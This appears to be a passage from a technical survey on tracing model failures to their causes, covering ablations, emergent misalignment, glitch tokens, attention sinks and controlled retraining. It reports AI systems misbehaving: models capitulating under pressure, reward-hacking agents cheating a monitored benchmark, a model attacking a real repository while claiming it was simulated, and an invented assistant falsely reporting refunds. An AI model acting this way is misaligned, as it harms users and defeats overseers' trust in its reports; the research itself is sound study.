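The second control is needed because the ablation can also change the model's first answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly and then abandons 20 of those answers under pressure. An ablation makes it get ten of those 20 wrong from the start and changes nothing else. The model now abandons ten of 90 correct answers, so its rate falls from 20% to 11%, although it is no better at resisting pressure. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by counting only questions that the model initially answered correctly both with and without the ablation. In the example, the rate would be 11% in both conditions.

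The negative control was to ablate the rejected direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B. If that had reduced capitulation just as much, the ablation might have been disturbing the model in some general way. The effect was not significant, but this control is weaker than it looks because the estimates for the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, only about one standard error, and the interval for the rejected direction includes a drop of 4.8 points. Removing a random direction from Qwen2.5 7B would be a more direct control because it would test for general disturbance in the same model.

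### Why an ablation can mislead

A mechanism can matter even if removing it changes little, because other components may compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. Suppose component A adds 3 to the margin in favour of a failing response. Component B adds nothing while A is active, but adds 2.5 when A's output is missing. If the margin starts at 2, the model fails 88% of the time. Removing A lowers the margin to 1.5, and the model still fails 82% of the time. The investigator can expose the compensation by holding B's output at its original value while removing A. The margin then falls to −1 and the failure rate to 27%.

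An ablation can also appear to work because it has damaged the model, since a model that produces gibberish no longer gives harmful advice. Dang and Ngo show that removing a direction can make some models collapse into repetition, so investigators need to check coherence and performance on unrelated tasks. The 10% limit on incoherence in OpenAI's experiments guards against the most obvious damage, but a model can lose a specific ability and still write fluent text.

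Even if we know where a mechanism acts, we may not know where to edit the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 study of factual knowledge, found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Nadaf later tried three ways of removing the persona subspace from the weights of a model with emergent misalignment, and none removed the misalignment.

One edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, but this component was only 0.3% of the total change. Another stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from writing into the subspace. After this edit, adding the persona to the activations still brought the behaviour back as strongly as before. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the subspace that the edit was supposed to have removed. All three edits translated activation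 directions into weight directions in the same way, so a better translation might work.

Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. Fang and colleagues use it to find the layers that store unwanted knowledge, then train those layers to forget it. They report nearly complete removal, with general performance falling by 3.1% on one benchmark and 1.7% on another. This doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, because the success could come from the method's new training objective and its limits on updates that would harm other knowledge. Applying the same updates to randomly chosen layers would show how much tracing contributes.

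### Ablation during training

Removing a direction from a finished model tests what the model uses now. Removing it throughout fine-tuning tests whether the model needs that direction to learn the failure. If the network computes its loss from $\tilde h=(I-uu^\top)h$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_h L = (I-uu^\top)\nabla_{\tilde h}L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\nabla_h L=0.$$

Changing $h$ along $u$ at the point of the ablation has no effect on the loss, so training has to fit the examples in some way other than strengthening that direction there. Casademunt and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They found directions by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, then removed those directions during training. Nadaf reports that the method reduced misalignment about tenfold.

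In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared the two kinds of ablation on a different failure. He fine-tuned small models on insecure code labelled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The models then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% without fine-tuning. The warnings gave little or no protection, and every output from the models trained on them included the warning text.

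Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to find four features that were unusually active when a model wrote insecure code. Setting them to zero while the model generated text left the failure rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with the same features held at zero brought the rate to 0%, though the model lost some general coding ability, a loss he describes as modest. He infers that other circuits compensated for the missing features in the finished model.

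Self-repair is only one possible explanation for the contrast. The four features may have mattered little, and the further fine-tuning alone could have removed the failure. Fine-tuning two control models on the same data, one with no features held at zero and the other with random features held at zero, could help separate these explanations. The link between the behaviour and the features is also indirect, because Enkhbayar measured the main failure rates in Llama 3.2 3B but took the features from Gemma 2 2B.

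Nadaf's experiment is a better comparison because he removed the same subspace either during or after fine-tuning and used random controls. Without an ablation, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems necessary for fine-tuning to create the misalignment, but the finished model may express it by other routes too. The later ablation could also just be a weaker intervention.

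The model stayed coherent, but it also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on. A score for how well it had learned that advice fell from 0.902 to zero. Perhaps the ablation kept the model from learning the advice at all, which would explain why the bad behavior didn't spread. The score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it can't show whether Nadaf removed a misaligned persona or the ability to portray any bad character. The experiment used only one model. The random subspace also probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace did, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity.

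The result also depends on where and how researchers intervene during training. When Nadaf allowed the persona in the activations but stopped the weights from updating along it, the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6% against 26.7%). This may be because updates in other directions can still change what reaches the existing weights, which may then write more of the persona into the activations. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated for the constant push. Nadaf also reports that when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the relevant features, the misalignment returned in a second pass through the data.

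### Mechanisms and their causes in training

The toxic persona is a product of training, so it is not a root cause in the sense used here. It appears to link the incorrect answers to the misaligned behaviour. Removing the incorrect answers prevents the misalignment, and so does blocking a similar persona during fine-tuning, at least in Nadaf's model. These findings are compatible because the data can act through the persona.

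Investigators can't tell from the persona feature alone which data strengthened it. In OpenAI's experiments, the feature became more active after training on bad advice about many subjects and on insecure code. The increase was smaller in a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests, but it occurred even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. An investigator who found the feature in a model with an unknown history would still have to search the training data and rewards, then retrain to test the suspected causes.

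Internal evidence can show that two similar failures probably have different causes. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, and some of the resulting models gave misaligned responses. Bad human answers produced only slightly more misalignment than good ones, and not consistently. The misaligned responses appeared alongside incoherent ones, and the toxic persona was not very active. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human answers before training, both misaligned and incoherent responses became less common. This suggests that the answers' unfamiliar style was at least partly responsible, so filtering out incorrect answers might have achieved little.

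Stopping the behaviour doesn't necessarily undo what the model learned. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Both models would have passed a test of broad misalignment, but at the end of training the one given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code.

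The persona's origin remains uncertain. The toxic persona feature comes from an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model and responds to villains in ordinary text, which suggests that the persona forms in pretraining. But Wang and colleagues did not test this by pretraining a model without such text, and Nadaf extracted his subspace from a post-trained model. Looking for that subspace in the base model and later checkpoints could show when it formed. The architecture may be partly responsible for other mechanisms, such as those behind failures on repeated tokens.

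## When is the architecture the cause?

Training can only adjust the parts a network has, so every failure depends on the architecture in some way, which makes the architecture easy to blame. A failure has an architectural cause if it changes when developers change the design and keep the training data the same. The effect is the difference in failure rates between training runs, as with the removal effect for training data. Developers can delete a text without replacing it, but they have to replace attention with something else, so the result depends on the alternative they choose. A fair comparison is also hard to arrange because the new design may have more weights or suit the learning rate better, and a lower failure rate could then just reflect better training.

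### Tokens that training hardly uses

Under-trained tokens show how a design and its data can together cause a failure. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, is part of the design. As *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains, developers usually train it separately from the network, with a greedy algorithm and a smaller dataset. If that dataset includes a forum where one user posted thousands of times, the username may get its own token. If the developers then leave the forum out of the pretraining text, the network will get almost no training on that token.

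Training does little for such a token. Its input embedding gets no gradient unless the token occurs in a text. Its output vector $u_a$ does get one at every step, since

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_a} = \big(p(a) - \mathbf 1[a \text{ is the correct token}]\big)\,h .$$

For a token that is never correct, this update only pushes $u_a$ away from the current activation $h$. All unused tokens get the same kind of push, so their vectors tend to end up pointing in similar directions. This helps investigators find them from the weights alone. When a user's prompt contains one, the model may respond erratically, which is why people call them glitch tokens.

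Either removing the token from the vocabulary or adding training texts that use it should prevent the failure, so the tokenizer and the gap in the training data are both root causes.

*MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers trained on the same corpus, using Llama models with about a billion weights. The tokenizers shared the first 90% of their vocabularies, but one filled the rest with multi-word entries and the other with more pieces of words. To find tokens that looked untrained, the researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, averaged their embeddings, and looked for real tokens close to that average. The multi-word tokenizer produced far fewer of these tokens. This tests a design change directly, although it counts embeddings that look untrained rather than failures.

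Training matters too, because models with the same tokenizer can have different glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found this for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 also share a tokenizer, and they had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, a similarity of 65%.

Strange vocabulary entries can also come from text that occurred too often in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives this explanation for the groups of ethically concerning words it found in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

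### Why attention has to go somewhere

An attention head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for each token it can see. It then averages the value vectors $v_j$ of those tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The limit $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The middle formula is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and the weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

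An attention head can bring its output close to zero by putting most of its attention on a token whose value vector is near zero. Suppose a head sees 100 tokens with scores of zero. Each gets a weight of 1%, and the output is the average of all the values. If the first token's score rises to 7, that token gets 92% of the attention and the other 99 divide the remaining 8%. Their contribution falls to about a twelfth of what it was.

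Trained transformers usually give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token means, and researchers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues that measured a model with 15 billion weights. The first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A sink is not a failure in itself. The network evidently relies on the first few tokens, because its predictions get drastically worse when a program that handles very long texts drops them from memory.

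### The repeated-word failure

When asked to repeat a single word many times, some models do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to the attention sink, mainly in Llama 2 7B.

The sink forms in two stages. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so the heads attend more to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark in its activations. One neuron in the first MLP perfectly separates marked tokens from unmarked ones. In the second layer, MLP neurons 7890 and 10411 respond to the mark and write very large values into the residual stream. Later attention layers then give that position a high weight.

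What the first layer detects is a token with nothing else in view, and a long run of identical tokens looks the same to it. If all the visible tokens are copies of one word, they all have the same value vector $v$, and

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v = v ,$$

because the weights add up to one. That is exactly the output for a text consisting of the word alone. The position encoding, which tells the network where each token stands, doesn't prevent this. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which changes the queries and keys but leaves the values alone.

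In practice some other text comes first, such as the request to repeat the word, but its influence shrinks as the run gets longer. If $k$ earlier tokens each have score $s$ and $n$ copies of the word have score zero, the earlier text gets a share of

$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}+n}.$$

With five earlier tokens and $s=2$, that is 79% after ten copies and under 2% after 2,000. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for position encodings that affect only queries and keys and keep them bounded. The repeated words then get the mark meant for the first token, the two neurons amplify it, and the repeated words become false sinks.

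To test this account, the researchers set the sink neurons to zero, which shrank the unusually large activations for both the first token and the repeated words. They found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, but the first attention layer's behaviour was specific to Llama 2.

Yona and colleagues' correction is narrower than an ablation. It takes one sink neuron's activation at the second token, where no sink should form, and copies it to every later position. The first token keeps its sink. In published examples from Llama 1, this stopped the drift, though the researchers report no success rate. On five standard benchmarks, the scores of Llama 1 and Llama 2 mostly moved by less than a point in either direction. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The researchers call the changes negligible, but Mistral's consistent drops suggest that the correction slightly reduces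 its performance.

The correction changes the model after training, so it shows how the failure happens but not its root cause. The formula $o_i=v$ follows from the architecture and holds for any training data, but training produced the neurons that react to the resulting value. Some words don't create sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often they are repeated, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether a sink forms. Yona and colleagues also say their correction doesn't remove the underlying weakness of causal transformers on repeated tokens.

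### Where sinks come from

Two papers from spring 2026 looked for the origin of the sink itself. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, begin with the averaging that attention performs. If the value vectors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the head's output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_i) = \sigma^2\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}^2 .$$

For equal weights over $n$ tokens, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. The first token has only itself to average, so its variance stays at $\sigma^2$, higher than that of later tokens. In Llama 2, this difference activates neuron 7890, which Yona and colleagues also found. The theory also applies to repeated words, because averaging identical values doesn't reduce their variance.

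Li and colleagues tested the idea by blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a sink. They also created a sink by amplifying how far a token's attention output deviated from the average. Enlarging the whole output by the same factor did not create one, so a large output alone isn't enough.

They then retrained the network with different designs, the kind of test that the definition of an architectural cause requires. The models had 152 million parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens of the same web text. One version replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, so the attention weights didn't have to add up to one. Another kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. Both changes greatly reduced the sink. The rescaled version also reached a lower validation loss than the ordinary design, 2.742 against 2.781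 averaged over four seeds. The sigmoid version learned more slowly than the ordinary one.

These results show that the design is a root cause of the sink, at least in small models. They also show that requiring weights to add up to one is not enough to produce a strong sink, since the version with rescaling kept that constraint. A model with a different design might still drift when repeating a word, for another reason.

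*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) describes a different circuit in an older model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first MLP turns the vector for position one into a few very large activations. These align with the query bias, a fixed term in the queries, which raises the first token's attention score for every later token.

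Without any intervention, later tokens gave the first token 56% of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Removing the query bias left 45% of the sink. Zeroing the three parts of the key matrix that read the large activations left 65%, while zeroing three random parts changed nothing. Erasing the first token's own embedding made almost no difference, so the sink doesn't depend on which word comes first. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's left only 3%.

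That last result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' theory as a general explanation. After the replacement, GPT-2's first token still attends only to itself, so it still avoids the averaging, yet the sink almost disappears. The causal mask may start the process in Llama 2, while the sink in GPT-2 may depend on the model's position vectors.

Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each component of the GPT-2 circuit is dispensable, because earlier studies had found sinks in models without query biases, without MLPs and without position encodings. An investigator who ablated the query bias in GPT-2 would correctly conclude that it contributes to the sink there, but leaving it out of the next model might not prevent a sink, because training could build one from other parts. The researchers analysed one finished model with 124 million weights and did not observe this process themselves.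 Their evidence about other designs comes from the work they cite.

### Giving attention somewhere else to go

If sinks form because heads need a way to output almost nothing, a design that offers another way should reduce them. Qiu and colleagues' gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between zero and one, which the network computes from the current token's activation $x_i$:

$$o_i' = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_g x_i)\odot o_i .$$

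A gate value near zero suppresses the head's output, regardless of where the head attended. Rizwan and colleagues report results from the 2025 experiments and from their own, which used models with only about a million weights.

| Design | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion weights, no gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
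| Gate on the values only | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 |
| One million weights, no gate | 31.6% | 75 |
| The same, with a gate | 26.1% | 36 |

In the large model, only a gate that varied by head and by input nearly eliminated the sink. The gate on the values removed most of the large activations but left much of the sink, so the sink can occur without large activations, even though the two usually occur together.

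The small models are too noisy to confirm the gate's effect on the sink, and Rizwan and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. Three ungated runs that differed only in their seeds gave sink values of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, while the gate lowered the average by only 5.5 points. The gates in the small models stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 against 0.116 in the large model, so these models had hardly learned to silence heads. The only clear effect was that the largest activations halved. The researchers also tested two hybrid designs based on Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window. Neither learned the retrieval task, so the researchers couldn't determine whether such designs read a long text more evenly.

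*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested a more direct remedy, a sink logit. It adds a learned constant $b$ to the softmax as if there were one more token, a phantom with no value vector:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The attention weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. In models with 124 million parameters, attention to the first token fell to 0.5% and moved to the phantom. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b puts 34% to 48% of its attention on its sink logit. This is good evidence that the heads use the first token to dispose of attention, since they stop using it when they have an alternative. In the same experiments, models with only a gate kept their first-token sink.

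*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found an intermediate effect. Gating weakened the sink by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4 but left it in largely the same place. When the researchers put an end-of-text token in the middle of a text, that token usually became the strongest sink, with or without a gate. These studies' results may differ because of the type of gate, model size or training length, so the claim that gated attention removes sinks is too broad.

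A design change can also reduce one kind of attention sink and leave another in place. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast shared information to the other positions. In image models, gating reduced the number of sinks of the first kind from 0.25 per image to zero but shifted computation towards the second kind.

Training also matters here. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues kept the ordinary softmax design and changed only the loss. Models trained to predict every token put 31.6% of their attention on the first one, compared with 4.9% for models trained to predict only the answer to a final question. The latter figure was nearly the same across all three seeds. Both groups answered about a third of the questions correctly.

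The sink, like under-trained tokens, seems to depend on both the training objective and the architecture, and changing either one can prevent it. The researchers' experiment supports their conclusion that the objective produces the sink. They also conclude that the architecture doesn't, but Li and colleagues removed the sink by changing the design and retraining with the same objective.

### Position bias

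Models often answer questions better when the relevant fact is near the start or end of a long text than when it is in the middle. This failure, known as "lost in the middle", could come from the architecture or from training texts that tend to put important information at the start or end.

The causal mask gives early tokens more influence on the last token because their information can reach it by more routes. Suppose a text has four tokens and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it. After one layer, the last token draws equally on all four. In the second layer, it also receives information about the first token through the second and third, which attended to the first token in the previous layer. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last position.

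| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two attention layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, each averaged with its input | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The last row simplifies the residual stream by having every layer keep half of what was already there. This preserves the last token's own contribution and produces a U-shape without any training or position encoding.

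In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of attention layers increases. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it. Their proof leaves out the residual stream. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) include it and find that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable.

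Position encodings usually have the opposite effect, favouring nearby tokens. One common type subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the attention score of a token $i-j$ places back. With $m=0.1$, a token 20 places back gets about 14% of the weight of an equally relevant current token. RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though less directly. Wu and colleagues show that such encodings partly offset the causal mask's bias towards the beginning of the text.

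One way to separate the effects of architecture from those of data is to test an untrained network. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) measured how strongly each position influences the output and found the U-shape at initialisation and again after ordinary pretraining. The paper doesn't claim that the bias is insurmountable. Influence is also not the same as accuracy, since a model could still retrieve a fact from the middle if training taught it to make good use of a weak signal.

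Wu and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks, varying both the architecture and where the useful information tended to appear. The U-shape emerged only with some kinds of data. The architecture seems to give the network an initial bias, which training can strengthen or weaken. To find out how much the architecture and the data each contribute to a failure in a real model, developers would have to train both architectures on data with and without the positional pattern.

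Removing the attention sink may not make a model retrieve facts more evenly from across a text. Rizwan and colleagues argue that the two problems are separate, but their evidence is weak. Their small models rarely scored much above 25%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the four values in the text at random. Two measurements of the gated model also disagree. In one, accuracy rose from about 22% for facts at the beginning of the text to 50% for facts at the end. In the other, it was 35.7% in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last.

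### A rejected explanation for counting errors

Some models can't count how often a word occurs in a short list. The cause may be architectural, because repeated words disrupt the first attention layer of Llama 2. Perhaps attention concentrates on one or two copies of the word and the model doesn't process the rest.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested this on five models. They had to count the word "apple" in a list of ten copies separated by spaces. For each model, Venkatesh calculated the entropy of the last token's attention over the list,

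$$H = -\sum_j a_j\log a_j ,$$

and averaged it over the layers. Entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one word and 2.30 if it is spread evenly over ten.

| Model | Answer (correct: 10) | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 2.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 2.05 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 2.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 2.13 |

Attention was spread almost evenly in all five models. The three that failed had about the same entropy as the two that succeeded, so collapse doesn't explain the errors. Venkatesh also compared the list with one in which "banana" replaced one "apple", and found nearly equal entropy. But all five models miscounted that list, so it can't serve as an example of correct counting.

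The test is too narrow to support Venkatesh's conclusion that it rules out the attention sink, because the calculation covers only the words in the list, not the first token of the prompt, where the sink is. However, the first token received the most attention in every model and condition, so the presence of a sink doesn't distinguish the models that failed from those that succeeded.

The tokenizer is not the cause either, because it encoded every list as exactly ten tokens. Other results suggest that the error is learned. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for lists of "apple", "cat" or "the", but correctly counted ten copies of the digit 0 or 1. Separating the words with commas fixed the count in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The same network can therefore produce the right count without any change to its weights.

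Venkatesh proposes that the models represent the correct count but a late MLP block then overwrites it. A simple linear classifier could read the count from the activations almost perfectly at nearly every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. However, each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so the classifier may have detected prompt length instead. At the layer 14 MLP, the model's top candidate answer changed from 12 to 8. Removing this MLP's output never corrected a wrong answer. The answer for 10 words stayed at 8, and the answer for 12 words changed from 8 to 16.

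In Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of a late MLP with its average on lists of different words changed the answer for ten words from 14 to 11. So the late MLPs contribute to the wrong answers but don't fully account for them. Since training set their weights, the next possible causes to examine are the texts and rewards that taught the models to answer 8 or 14. Venkatesh's experiments did not look for those.

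## Which experiments confirm a suspected cause?

Data attribution, reward audits and ablations can narrow the search to a few suspected causes, such as a group of preference pairs or one part of a reward. Retraining once with one of these removed and comparing the result with the released model is not enough to confirm the cause, because the two models will probably differ in other ways too.

### Controls

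Suppose a developer suspects 10,000 of its preference pairs of causing a failure. The investigator returns to the last checkpoint before the model trained on them, which is the end of SFT, and repeats preference training without them. The control is a second run from the same checkpoint with all the pairs. Because both runs start from that checkpoint, differences in pretraining or SFT can't explain the result. If the restart is mid-stage, the investigator also has to restore the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser's record of past gradients, or the restart itself may change the model.

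Removing data means that the model either trains for fewer steps or sees the remaining examples more often, as in the experiments of Bouadi and colleagues, who kept the number of updates constant. A control run that removes an equally large random set of examples has the same side effect, so it shows how much of the change comes from the smaller dataset. This control is not enough if all the suspect pairs concern harmful requests, because removing them also leaves fewer harmful requests to learn from. A second control, which removes other pairs about harmful requests, tests whether the suspect pairs matter more than others about such requests.

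Repeating each run with several seeds shows how much the failure rate varies by chance. The investigator should choose the test, the scoring rule and the number of runs in advance, because someone who chooses them after seeing the results can usually find a combination that supports the suspicion.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop fixes for failures such as deception. Each agent had to write up its method before training, and the system froze the text so that nobody could adapt the explanation to the result. A monitor still flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

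### What to change

Removing the suspect is the most direct test. Its main weakness is redundancy among the training examples.

Reversing preference labels has a larger effect, but one that is harder to interpret. DPO gives each pair a weight in the update,

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. Suppose other data has raised $\Delta$ to 3. The pair then has a weight of 0.05 and teaches the model very little. Reversing the pair changes the sign of $\Delta$, and the weight rises to 0.95. The reversed pair can therefore change the model a lot even if the original did almost nothing. In OLMo 2, even switching random labels made harmful responses rarer.

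Dropping one component of a reward gives the others more influence, and GRPO can amplify them further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A useful control is to shuffle the component's scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of rewards roughly the same but removes the scores' information about the responses. The runs with original and shuffled scores will soon produce different rollouts. This difference is part of the reward's effect, so the investigator shouldn't force both runs to use the same rollouts.

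One experiment is to vary the dose, training with, say, none, a quarter, half, all and twice the suspect data. If the dose had no effect, the five failure rates would come out in rising order by chance only once in 120 experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) planted benchmark questions with their answers in the pretraining data of an OLMo 2 model. Planting them four times inflated the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 times by 19 points. A flat curve doesn't rule out the suspect data, because if a hundred examples are enough to teach a behaviour, cutting ten thousand to five thousand will change nothing.

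An investigator can also introduce the suspected cause into a model that lacks it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. For the assessment, it built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of the eight production Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs.

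This supports the claim that training on reward hacks can produce such an attack. It doesn't show that OpenAI's agents learned it that way, since other kinds of training might have the same effect. It also doesn't explain the failures of Claude Mythos 5, which was the worst production model in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

### Two suspected causes at once

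In an invented example, a customer-service model tells users that it has issued refunds when it hasn't. The developer suspects both 2,000 SFT examples in which the assistant announces a refund without using the refund tool and a reward bonus for replies that report a solved problem. Starting from the checkpoint before SFT, the developer trains the model with both suspected causes, with each one alone, and with neither, using three seeds per condition. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test conversations in which the model falsely claims to have issued a refund.

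| Training includes | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and bonus | 46 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| Examples only | 34 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Bonus only | 35 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| Neither | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With seed 1 alone, each suspected cause seems to matter somewhat. Dropping the bonus lowers the failure rate from 46% to 34%, and removing the examples lowers it to 35%. Both effects disappear when the other seeds are included. Dropping the bonus raises the rate by 7 points with seed 2 and lowers it by 1 with seed 3. The average across the three seeds is a drop of 2 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 26 to a rise of 22. More test conversations would hardly narrow this interval, because the sampling error of each rate is already only about 1.5 points. If the true effect were a drop of 2 points, the developer would need about 180 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of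 detecting it.

An investigator who removed one suspect at a time would probably give up on both. But removing both lowers the rate by 36 points, with an interval from 25 to 47. Either suspect is enough to keep the failure going. The interaction compares the effect of the examples when the bonus is present with their effect when it is absent:

$$(40-37) - (38-4) = -31.$$

Without the three runs in the last row, nobody could calculate this.

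A ceiling can also produce an interaction in percentage points. Suppose the failure rate is 50% with neither factor and 90% with either one alone. If their effects on the logit of the failure rate add up, the rate with both is 98.8%, and the interaction is again −31 points. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation with logits. In the refund example, the interaction in logits is still large, at −2.6, so a ceiling doesn't explain it.

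Testing every combination of five suspects would take 32 versions of the model, and each additional suspect doubles that number. Starting by removing all five together takes less work. If the failure persists, something else must be sufficient to cause it. If it disappears, the investigator can put the suspects back one at a time, and then in pairs if no single one restores the failure.

Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Claude Mythos 5 had a similar problem, because their training differed in two ways. The first was trained in early environments meant to teach appropriate boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. The second left these environments out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though the gap was within the usual variation between runs. Even a much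 larger gap would not have shown which change caused it. Anthropic released the second version, which its employees found much more usable, and now considers leaving out the environments a mistake.

### Why a remedy does not identify the cause

The developer of the refund model could block false claims with a filter, tell the model to check the tool's output first, or train it on a few hundred correct conversations. Any of these might work, whether the failure came from the SFT examples, the bonus or pretraining. For example, if new training lowers the failing response's margin from +1 to −4, the failure rate drops from 73% to 2%, whatever produced the original +1.

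Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 found a remedy but not a root cause. In the most serious of the four incidents, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It kept claiming to be in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and looked for its source in the model's training. Milder forms appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in reinforcement learning. Since the rate didn't rise, the training environments don't seem to have rewarded the habit directly.

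Anthropic then went back to a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning and trained a second branch with more alignment environments. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, across twelve scenarios, each run five times. The average score was 5.2 at the shared checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new branch.

The shared starting point makes this a good comparison, but each branch was trained only once, so the 60 test runs don't measure variation between training runs. The result suggests that Mythos 5 would have had less of the problem with broader alignment training. By the definition used here, that makes the narrower training a contributing cause, provided repeated runs show the same difference. It can't be the origin, because the biased reasoning was already stronger before the branches split. The experiment also used a broader set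 of environments than the one Anthropic had left out, so it doesn't measure the effect of leaving that set out.

### What the automated researchers found

The agents of Chen and colleagues show how far remedies can go without a diagnosis. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a finished open model with 2 to 7 billion weights, and each method got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not use benchmark data or the outputs of a stronger model. Their score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

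$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}.$$

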